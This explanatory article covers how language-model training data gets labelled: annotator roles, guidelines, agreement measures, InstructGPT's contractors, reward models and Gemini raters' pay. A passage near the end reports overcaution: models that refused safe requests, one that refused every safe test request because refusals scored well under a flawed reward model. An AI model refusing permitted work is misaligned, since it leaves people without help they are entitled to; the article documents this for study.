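# Who labels training data for language models: linguists, annotator guidelines and cultural knowledge

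## How a text gets its label: the people, the guideline and the measure of agreement

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgments to data so that a computer program can learn from them. A label may be a category (this email is spam), a score (this reply gets 4 out of 5 for politeness) or a choice between two texts. The person who assigns it is called an annotator, though companies also use labeller, rater, grader or AI trainer. Platforms' spam and abuse filters learn directly from such labels. The language model behind a chatbot first learns to continue text by training on a huge amount of unlabelled writing. Labels are used later, in post-training, which turns the model into an assistant through demonstrations and feedback, much of it from people.

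Suppose a social media company wants a filter for hate speech, and one of the posts in its sample reads: "Another boatload this morning. Send the vermin back." Most readers will take this as an attack on migrants. But if the author lives in a harbour town that gets three cruise ships a day, they may be complaining about tourists, which few people would call hate speech. An annotator still has to pick a label for the post, and before that, someone else has to decide which labels exist and what counts as a reason for choosing one.

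### From an engineer's request to a gold label

A project of this kind often begins with an engineer who needs data but cannot yet say exactly what kind. The request may be no more than "hateful posts" and one or two examples. At many technology companies it goes to an analytical linguist, who designs labelling projects, writes the instructions, trains annotators and analyses errors. The linguist first asks whether the filter will delete posts or only pass them to a human moderator, which languages it will cover, how many posts the engineer needs for each label, and where they will come from. The source matters because a random sample will contain very little hate, while a sample collected by searching for slurs will miss the vermin post, which contains no slur.

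The next step is the taxonomy, the set of labels with their definitions and relations. O'Reilly's *The Basics*, a textbook chapter on annotation, describes it as a triple: a list of terms, the relations between them, and an interpretation of each term. For a spam filter, the terms are *spam* and *not spam*, the relation is that every email is one or the other, and the interpretation of spam is "something we don't want!" The triple for hate speech is just as quick to write down, but nearly all the difficulty is in the interpretation. A good taxonomy covers every post and keeps the overlap between labels small. If the only labels are *hateful* and *not hateful*, an annotator who cannot tell whether a post's author means migrants or tourists has to guess. The linguist may therefore add a third label for posts that nobody can judge without more context, but tired annotators will be tempted to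 use it to avoid hard decisions.

The linguist then drafts the annotation guideline, which defines the labels and gives rules for hard cases, and tests it on a few people. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. They began with eight annotators, ran a program that estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of answers, and dropped one. The full task went to 262 people. The posts worth reading in a pilot are those on which people disagree. If only half the group calls the vermin post hateful, the linguist looks for the gap in the rule, rewrites the rule and runs another pilot. O'Reilly treats several such rounds as normal before anyone trains a model.

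How much training annotators get depends on who employs them. Some work for the company itself and others for a vendor, an outside firm that recruits and manages annotators. On a long project, they go through practice items and may have to pass a test before their labels count. People who pick up a task for a few minutes on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk may see only a page of instructions.

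Production mostly means labeling thousands of posts, ideally with at least two people on each, while a project manager watches for problems. Google's job posting *Technical Program Manager III, AI/ML Data Analysis, Search* (2026) lists among the duties designing automatic checks for "careless responding" and for straight-lining, which means giving the same answer item after item.

When annotators disagree about a post, either the majority wins or the post goes to adjudication, where someone who knows the guideline well compares the answers and decides. The result is the gold label, which everybody then treats as correct. Engineers train the filter on part of the gold data and test it on posts that were not used in training. They measure what share of the posts it flagged were hateful (precision) and what share of the hateful posts it flagged (recall).

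The linguist then reads the mistakes and sorts them by cause. Some come from the model or from sparse training data, some from an annotator's slip, and some from the guideline. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that these causes are hard to tell apart because annotators usually do not record which rule they applied. Suppose the gold label for the vermin post is *not hateful*. The annotator may have thought the post was about tourists, or may have thought it was about migrants and believed that the policy does not protect them. The label is the same in both cases, but each calls for a different repair. In its review of earlier work, the paper found only one project, on antisemitism, that required annotators to name the applicable rule for every item.

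Hard cases can show that the labelling scheme needs revising. In O'Reilly's example, annotators who sort names into organizations, persons, places and times struggle with Easter, Thanksgiving and 9-11, which are more than dates, so the taxonomy gains a category for events. Any text labelled under the old scheme then needs to be checked again.

### The linguist and the annotator

Hadas Kotek, a linguist and machine-learning engineer, leads the Human Evaluation group on Apple's Responsible AI team. She is in charge of data and evaluation for the company's generative AI products, and of policy and taxonomy work for its models. Jobs like hers have many titles, including analytical linguist, AI linguist, language engineer and annotation project lead. Google uses "analytical linguist", and for a senior one in its advertising business it asked for ten years' experience of managing "human computation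 programs", which farm out small judgments to large numbers of people. The work is older than chatbots. Around the mid-2010s, UC Santa Cruz's *Bridging the digital-human language divide* profiled Brianna Kaufman, an analytical linguist at Google who designed tasks for people judging advertisements, such as whether someone who searches for a lock should see an ad for a door lock, keys or a locksmith.

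LinkedIn's *Senior AI Linguist* gives the fullest recent description of the job. The linguist turns vague notions of quality into rating scales and lists of failure types, designs the task, trains the vendor's staff, and holds calibration sessions to make annotators' judgments more consistent. The linguist also does some of the labelling, audits finished work, settles disputes and analyses errors, and needs enough Python to do the statistics.

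Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, describes the annotator's job in *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026). It asks for a year or more of experience in content moderation or similar work and sets applicants an annotation test, but requires no degree. The annotators apply the company's safety guidelines to text from people and models, and write prompts meant to provoke bad answers. They work on hourly contracts, whereas the linguist at LinkedIn is salaried. In the running example, the linguist defines *hateful* and is responsible for whether a crowd can apply the definition, while the annotator decides whether the post fits it. Cohere also expects its annotators to report unclear rules, which they are well placed to do because an annotator will probably meet the cruise-ship problem before the linguist does.

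Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. Amazon Web Services' *ML Data Linguist III* is an annotation job, despite its title. Linguists also don't write all the guidelines. At Google, a technical writer drafts and revises rater instructions and tries out new workflows as a pilot user (*Staff Technical Writer, AI Data*, 2025). For the manager's post in Search, Google prefers a doctorate in a field such as quantitative psychology, because it sees rating a chatbot's answers as a measurement problem, like designing an exam.

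Linguists mainly contribute method. They have practice in finding patterns in messy data, spotting exceptions and explaining language tasks to people who have never done them. A specialist in tone languages and a specialist in noun phrases can do the job equally well, but their training doesn't mean they know how people in a given harbour town talk about tourists. A project can therefore have trained linguists and still lack knowledge of a community's speech. LinkedIn lists working with "localization/language experts" as a separate qualification, preferred but not required.

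### What a guideline contains

A typical guideline opens with the task and its purpose, explains the software, defines each label, gives examples and answers frequent questions. The definition can be short. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave one group of annotators a single sentence defining hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members because they belong to it.

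An annotator can't tell from that sentence which groups are protected, whether migrants count as one, or whether comparing people to animals is abusive in itself. They also can't tell how to label a slur that the author quotes in order to condemn it, a slur that members of the group use among themselves, or a post that does not show whom it is about. A full guideline is meant to answer these questions, with an example for each, which makes it long. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of rules for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. They also concede that no guideline covers every case, since even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Writing the rules takes familiarity with the posts themselves, because a linguist will not write a rule for a kind of post they have never seen, such as a complaint about cruise ships.

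The people who write guidelines assume that many annotators will skim them and that some will not read them at all. This is a problem with a large, remote crowd, because the guideline may be the writer's only way to communicate with annotators, and the writer can't see when they are confused. So writers put much of their effort into examples, which even a hurried reader may glance at, into length and layout, and into designing the task so that the natural way to click through it is also the right one. For instance, a button labelled "I can't tell who this is about" shows annotators that option even if they haven't read the guideline.

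### Measuring agreement

The usual test of a guideline is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when one label is rare, and hateful posts are rare on most platforms.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 posts. They agree that 5 are hateful and 85 are harmless. Ana alone calls five of the other 10 hateful, and Ben alone calls the remaining five hateful. They agree on 90 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90, which seems very good.

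Now ask how often they would agree by luck. Each of them called 10 posts hateful and 90 harmless. If both had scattered those labels over the posts at random, they would both have said *hateful* with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both *harmless* with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually gained:

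kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because Ana and Ben agreed on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them labeled hateful. Those are the posts the filter is meant to find. If Ben had labeled all 100 posts harmless without reading them, he would still have agreed with Ana on 90, but kappa would have been 0. If half the posts had been hateful, with 45 agreed on in each category and the other 10 split evenly, the same raw agreement of 0.90 would have given a kappa of 0.80.

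That last case also shows that kappa depends on the share of hateful posts in the sample, so a team cannot safely use it to rank two datasets unless their shares are similar. The thresholds for judging kappa have little justification. A well-known 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch puts 0.44 in the "moderate" band, but they based the bands on personal opinion. Some critics reject kappa's model of chance, because unsure annotators do not choose labels at random. Companies still use kappa, along with Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more annotators. Google wants its manager in Search to set a baseline for such figures and track them over time.

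A high kappa means that the annotators read the instructions in the same way, as O'Reilly's chapter points out, but it does not prove that the labels are right. Suppose the guideline counts a post as hateful only if it contains a slur. Every annotator will label the vermin post as not hateful, kappa will be close to 1, and the filter will learn to allow posts that call people vermin. The same happens if all the annotators miss a local insult because none of them has ever heard it.

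Low agreement can also mislead, by making good labels look bad. Pei and Jurgens object that judging quality by agreement assumes a true answer exists and treats every disagreement as a mistake. That suits tagging nouns and verbs much better than rating offensiveness. In their own ratings of Reddit comments, individuals differed a great deal, and agreement was just 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Yet the average rating of each comment was fairly stable, correlating at 0.67 with the scores an earlier team had collected for the same comments.

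The average rating may also depend on who the annotators are. White participants' ratings correlated with the older scores at 0.66, while those of Black and Asian participants correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably White. Some of the gap may also be due to group size. In a sample that mirrors the US population, the smaller groups supply fewer ratings per comment, so their averages are noisier and correlate less with any other scores.

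### One rule or many opinions

Whether disagreement is an error depends on what the labels are for, which is the central point of Röttger and colleagues' paper. In prescriptive labelling, annotators all apply one rule stated in the guideline, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that it was unclear. In descriptive labelling, annotators report their own judgment, and disagreement is information about what people think. Under a prescriptive scheme, a rule about unclear targets decides the label for the vermin post. Under a descriptive one, the finding might be that 12 of 20 people took the post as hateful and 8 did not, and that disagreement would not need to be resolved.

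A platform that has to treat users alike needs the prescriptive approach, which *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also assigns to content moderation. A written rule also lets outsiders read it and argue with it. But if the people targeted by hate speech have no part in choosing the rule, their view of what counts as hate speech may never enter the data.

Descriptive labelling suits research on who objects to what. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite found that people in eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while in all eight they judged support for mass murder very harmful. The method is expensive because a fair picture of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per text. Another project they cite collected judgments from 641 people on 15 texts. There is also no sure way to tell an unusual opinion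 from a careless mistake. And if a team finally reduces the answers to one label by majority vote, to fit standard training methods, it loses the record of disagreement that it paid to collect.

Röttger and colleagues argue that problems arise when a team never decides whether annotators should apply a rule or give their own opinions. Annotators then fill the gaps in a loose definition with their own views, and the resulting data neither follows a rule nor surveys a population. Under one 2016 guideline, for example, annotators had to judge whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Röttger and colleagues say this indecision is usual in the field, but only two of the eleven English abuse datasets in their own selective review fit neither type. Several of the others lean towards one type, though their creators didn't state a choice.

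Their experiment tests how much a guideline can change the labels people choose. Sixty annotators in Britain, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two groups could open a detailed guideline through a link, while the other had only the one-sentence definition.

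| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Personal feeling | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Criteria | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Criteria | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking for an objective judgment made no visible difference by itself. People given a one-sentence definition disagreed about as much as people who gave their feelings, and about the same posts. The detailed guideline raised agreement. Agreement could hardly have risen so far if most of the group had ignored the link to the guideline, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who writes guidelines.

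The low figures should be read with care because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and balanced each group between men and women in the hope of more disagreement. Ordinary posts would probably have given higher kappas in the descriptive and control groups, and so a smaller gap between them and the guideline group. If anything, the hard posts make the guideline group's 0.78 more impressive. Its labels were more uniform, but a bad guideline might have achieved that too, so the experiment cannot show whether they were better.

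### From labels to an assistant's behaviour

A hate speech filter learns directly from its labels. It assigns each post a category, and training reduces the mismatches between those categories and the gold labels. An assistant has to write whole answers, and people's judgments enter its training in two main ways. Suppose a user pastes in the vermin post and asks whether it is hateful.

On the first route, an annotator writes a demonstration, which is the answer the assistant ought to give. It might say that the answer depends on who was on the boat, then explain in a sentence why *vermin* is an ugly word for people in either case. Training makes the model more likely to produce that text, word by word, when given the question. The model can pick up the writer's length, tone and habits along with the content. Demonstrations are slow to write, and they depend on annotators who can write the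 answer as well as recognise it.

In the second method, called preference comparison, the model produces two or more answers and the annotator says which is better. Cohere's annotators make these comparisons using project guidelines that cover accuracy, helpfulness, tone and safety, and they justify each choice in writing. OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, with a team of about forty contractors.

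Comparisons are too few to guide a model directly, so engineers first use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Call the scores of answers A and B r_A and r_B. The standard formula turns the gap between them into a prediction of what an annotator will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.5. If A is one point ahead, it is σ(1), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. When A is one point ahead and the annotator prefers A, the correction is small. If the annotator prefers B instead, the correction is nearly three times as strong and in the opposite direction. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. The assistant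 then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose 100 annotators compare an answer that calls the vermin post hateful with one that calls it merely rude, and 73 prefer the first. Under the formula, the reward model can fit this split almost exactly by scoring the first answer one point higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards that answer for every user. The score doesn't record who the other 27 were or what they knew about the harbour. If they were the only annotators who lived there, an engineer could find that out only from a record of who chose which answer.

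## InstructGPT: forty contractors and the instructions they were given

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of the people who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, including how OpenAI chose them, what it told them and how often they agreed. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by turning GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, into an assistant. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of the full GPT-3 to those of the full GPT-3.

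The forty or so annotators wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, this gave the reward model far more comparisons than prompts. The annotators also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts in the demonstration set, because early on few people were typing instructions into GPT-3. The same small group therefore often supplied both the question and the demonstration answer. More than 96% of the data was in English.

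### Choosing the forty

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Some OpenAI customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the company wanted people who would notice when a text might hurt someone. It screened candidates in four ways.

Candidates first marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and then ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both the marks and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked them, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

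The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own judgments on sensitive content and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They did not score the last question, and they acknowledge that their final choice was subjective.

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors which groups they could recognise sensitive speech about because they wanted a team that could together cover many groups, but the law did not let them hire by demographic criteria. Self-assessment is a weak substitute because someone who has never heard a local insult doesn't know that they would miss it. The researchers report no check on the answers.

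On the other tests, candidates earned points mostly for judging texts as the researchers did. This is a reasonable way to find people who will apply a rule consistently, but a candidate could lose points for a correct answer, for instance by flagging an insult the researchers did not know.

### Who answered the survey

OpenAI later sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5%, or one person.

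Ouyang and colleagues write that their annotators mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia. But Filipinos and Americans made up only 39% of the answers in their survey, so the statement holds only if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia. The survey may have caused the confusion, because its results list "Southeast Asian" as an ethnicity, which 53% chose, but have no entry for South Asians. A pilot with one Bangladeshi annotator would probably have revealed the missing category.

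All 19 annotators who answered the survey agreed that the instructions were clear, and 17 felt that the pay was fair. About a third found the work repetitive. These answers are encouraging, but they come from fewer than half the team, and unhappy annotators may have been less likely to answer a survey from the company that paid them. The researchers thank the annotators by name in their acknowledgements, in a list of forty entries that includes one repeat.

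OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with the annotators. The researchers trained new annotators, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a similar arrangement on another OpenAI project, with contractors paid by the hour and instructions sent over Slack. A chat room lets guideline writers see when annotators are confused, but it also leaves some of the rules in old messages that outsiders cannot read.

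### The guideline

Ouyang and colleagues print a long excerpt from the instructions for judging answers. Annotators had to consider whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless.

A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. The guideline's examples of harmful content include abusive language, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that nobody asked for.

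When these aims conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come first under the guideline. An annotator should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

If a user asks for the history of a harbour town, annotators should prefer a detailed page with a minor date wrong to a single accurate sentence. If the user asks how much of a medicine to take, they should prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with a small error in the dose. When two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators choose the one less likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if the task doesn't make clear which that is. For borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

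The rule sets a clear order for the questions but gives no measure of "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful". It ends with an instruction to use one's best judgment, so two careful annotators could follow it and still choose differently.

The researchers initially asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

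Cultural knowledge appears most plainly in a line about "being sensitive to internationality", which says that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. This advice is more useful to an American annotator than to one in Dhaka. Applied literally, the part about football gives the wrong result for a user in Ohio, and annotators could not see the setting in which a prompt was written. Almost any annotator would understand both examples once reminded, but a reminder doesn't help with a word whose local meaning the annotator has never learned. Annotators generally had instructions to skip tasks beyond their expertise, though some used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak.

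### Two orders of priority

The printed excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which annotators judged the finished models and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness. For the training data, annotators put helpfulness first, so the excerpt does not show the priorities that shaped InstructGPT.

The researchers write that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. But training for these qualities would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers were not ready to decide which ones, so they left the problem for later work. The acceptable level of risk varies by application, and a model that learns to refuse may also start turning down innocent requests.

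InstructGPT usually did what a user asked even when the result could be harmful, much as one would expect from a model whose annotators had put the user's wishes first. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text, but more when asked for maximally biased text. The researchers did not train a second model with the priorities reversed, so nobody knows how much of this behavior came from the guideline and how much from training a model to follow instructions at all.

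The InstructGPT researchers suspect that another of the model's habits, hedging, came from the instructions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. They think annotators may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and that the model learned to hedge through the reward model. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

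### Agreement, and agreement among whom

Annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group, which took no screening test and produced no training data, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, the InstructGPT paper cites an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

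If we ignore ties and put chance agreement at one half, the figures for the two groups correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. This is respectable for open-ended questions, but on many comparisons a different annotator would have trained the model toward the opposite preference. OpenAI could rarely identify these comparisons because, to save money, it usually had only one person label each one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* generally gave about 5% of its tasks to ten annotators each, which estimates disagreement cheaply but doesn't show which of the other tasks annotators would disagree on.

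Oddly, the unscreened group agreed more. The gap is larger than the margins of error, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it. The second group may have had easier comparisons, for example between a good answer and one that ignored the question. Either way, high agreement does not seem to have depended on the screening test.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned only the tastes of the annotators who trained it. In one test, a second group of annotators, who had not trained the model, compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original annotators had. In another, the researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those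 of the left-out annotators with 69.6%.

The small drop shows that the reward models had learned more than individual annotators' quirks. They predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had not been trained on almost as well as one annotator's choices predict another's. But all five groups belonged to a team that OpenAI had selected for agreement with its researchers, and everyone on it worked from the same guidelines and shared a chat room.

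Suppose four of the forty had lived in the harbour town where "vermin" might mean cruise passengers. A random split would scatter them across the groups, so in each round they would be a small minority of both the annotators who trained the reward model and those who tested it. A reward model that didn't reflect what they knew would therefore lose very little accuracy. A harder test would train on annotators from one country and test on annotators from another, using prompts on which the two countries differ. The team was probably too small for that, since at most three or four of those who answered the survey came from any one country.

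The second group is a somewhat better test because its members had not passed the screening. But they came from the same vendors, and they compared InstructGPT with a model that often failed to do what the user had asked. People almost anywhere would prefer the answer that follows the instruction, so we can learn little from this group's preference about questions on which cultures disagree, such as what counts as an insult or how to talk about religion.

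Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment with the second group preliminary and write that they aligned the model to a particular set of people. These included the annotators, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in the chat room, and the customers who sent in the prompts. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees and so was tilted towards their networks. The researchers add that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority group, whose members should perhaps count for more. But OpenAI's survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's background to their labels.

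### Gaps in later instructions

OpenAI had put off the problem of when a model should refuse a request. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it told contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. In the system card, a document on the model's risks, OpenAI admitted that the model still sometimes misbehaved on prompts for which "instructions to labelers were underspecified". An early version was also too cautious and refused, for example, to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

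*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, describes an experiment in which annotators ranked possible replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The example doesn't show where these annotators lived, although people who argue that annotators impose their own culture on a model are often tempted to cite it. An American might have chosen the number because it was familiar, but a Filipino might also have chosen it because a reply with a phone number looks more useful than one without. Mu and colleagues blame the instructions, arguing that annotators fall back on personal biases when a guideline leaves a gap. They do not report how many annotators made this choice. OpenAI's 2022 guideline had already warned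 against assuming that every user is American, but a warning about football and presidents may not make anyone think of phone numbers.

In another case, OpenAI wanted a model that would refuse dangerous requests and answer safe ones. For each prompt, annotators used a model to generate four answers, trying to include both good and bad ones, and rated each from 1 to 7. They knew the safety policies and had been labelling similar prompts for months. After the first round of training, the model refused every safe request in the test.

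The mix of answers caused the problem, because a reward model learns that refusing a safe request is bad only if it sees such refusals with low ratings. The instructions asked for diverse answers but did not specify how many safe prompts should have a refusal among their four answers, and only about a third did. Refusals with a good rating therefore outnumbered refusals with a bad one by three to one. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, so the assistant refused safe requests as an easy way to get a high score. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

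Those ratings could all have been correct, so measuring agreement or retraining annotators would not have revealed the problem. The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about fifty. The next model did better but still refused about 15% of safe requests in human evaluations, compared with about 2% for a model trained without safety labels.

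Mu and colleagues had a reason to dwell on the weaknesses of human data, because they were arguing for a method that needs far fewer human labels and uses a language model to check answers against written rules. But the failure they report was in their own instructions, and their description of the routine work is probably typical. Each week, someone audited a sample of labels to look for gaps in the guideline. The researchers had to explain what they meant by "diverse" and kept adding examples after the annotators had started.

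### The Model Spec and its readers

In May 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* stated that the company intended to use it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers", its name for annotators. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Model Spec aims to guide AI behavior* reported that OpenAI also planned, in the longer term, to find out whether models could learn from the document directly. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Interconnects, linked the InstructGPT instructions to the new document.

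Like an annotation guideline, OpenAI's Model Spec has general aims, rules for conflicts and short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, and the bad one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rules. This is very close to asking for high inter-annotator agreement.

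InstructGPT's annotators weighed how helpful an answer was against how much harm it might do, whereas the Spec resolves conflicts by ranking instructions by their source. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a developer or user can change. A user can have the model mock them, even though it avoids abuse by default, but no user can get help making a bomb. A person labelling answers under this scheme has less to weigh up but must know which rules are fixed and who wrote each instruction.

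Whether annotators still work from the Spec is unclear. OpenAI says it wrote the document for its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Its 2026 account does not mention annotators, though they may still use the Spec. The same account describes much of the Spec as a simpler version of existing policy work, with some internal policy distinctions left out. Annotators may therefore have longer guidelines that the public does not see, or a language model may now do much of the work of applying the rules.

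OpenAI has become more open about the behaviour it wants from its models. It put the 2025 Model Spec in the public domain, and in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well models follow it. It has been less open about its annotators. Mu and colleagues describe their annotators' experience in the main text of their 2024 paper, but not how many there were or where they lived. The 2026 account of the Spec includes no equivalent of the survey, screening test or agreement figures published in 2022.

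Job advertisements such as Cohere's provide a little of the missing information. They describe the people a company hopes to hire, but not who got the jobs or how often those workers agree with each other.

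## Google's contract raters for Gemini and the market for specialist annotators

Google's chatbot Gemini also depends on contract annotators, whom Google calls raters. Some have told a union and several journalists details that job advertisements leave out, such as how much they earned and how their instructions changed. Many of those who have spoken publicly worked in the United States for GlobalLogic, an engineering and outsourcing company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi. Most were campaigning for better conditions or had lost their jobs, so they may not be typical, but their accounts of pay, at least, can be compared with one another.

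### Who GlobalLogic hired

Google used raters for its search engine long before it had a chatbot. In 2023, contractors at two other vendors, Appen and Accenture, were judging answers from Bard, Gemini's forerunner. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation, some earned as little as $14 an hour and had as little as three minutes per task. Their instructions did not require a "rigorous fact check".

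In the same year Google began building a team of "super raters" at GlobalLogic. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario had left a job in elementary schools after almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers wrote to him on LinkedIn. He started on May 1, 2023, as one of the first 25 super raters. By summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it then used staffing agencies to find more. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), a summary of reporting by Wired, puts the eventual number of super raters as high as 2,000 and mentions writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees among them.

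Super raters usually had a master's degree or a doctorate. Generalist raters did the same kind of work for less money. Levario graded and rewrote the model's answers, and also drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, a job that analytical linguists do at other companies. A colleague, Dr. Harbin, told The Christian Science Monitor that the work was like marking a high-school paper copied from the internet. Harbin and several other former GlobalLogic workers complained that the company did not treat them as professionals.

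By early 2025 GlobalLogic had about 1,800 generalist and super raters working on Google's products, and by May it had about 1,400. Google does not publish a total for all its vendors, but Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that it might be as high as 12,000 people at seven to ten companies. If that is right, nearly everything known about Google's raters comes from a group that is perhaps an eighth of the total.

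### Pay and layoffs

In April 2025 the raters published the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, addressed to GlobalLogic and Google, with results from a pay survey that employees had run. The letter gives a pay range and an average for each job, while Goreja separates super raters GlobalLogic employed directly from those who came through other firms.

| Group | Hourly pay | Average | Source |
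|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist raters | $16.00–19.57 | $17.47 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Super raters, all | $20–30 | $21.85 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Super raters, direct | $28–32 | not given | Goreja |
| Super raters, subcontracted | $18–22 | not given | Goreja |

These figures are fairly consistent. One rater told Wired that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contract. If four in five super raters earned $20 an hour and the rest earned $30, the average would be $22, very close to the letter's $21.85. Fraizer also found that subcontractors made about two thirds of what their co-workers did. The sources disagree about the lowest wage, and the raters do not say how many people answered their survey, but there is little reason to doubt that people doing the same work earned very different amounts.

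Of the raters in the letter's survey, 82.5% had no paid time off, and 70% of those who had been promoted got no raise. GlobalLogic classified Levario as temporary for a year, which meant no holiday pay.

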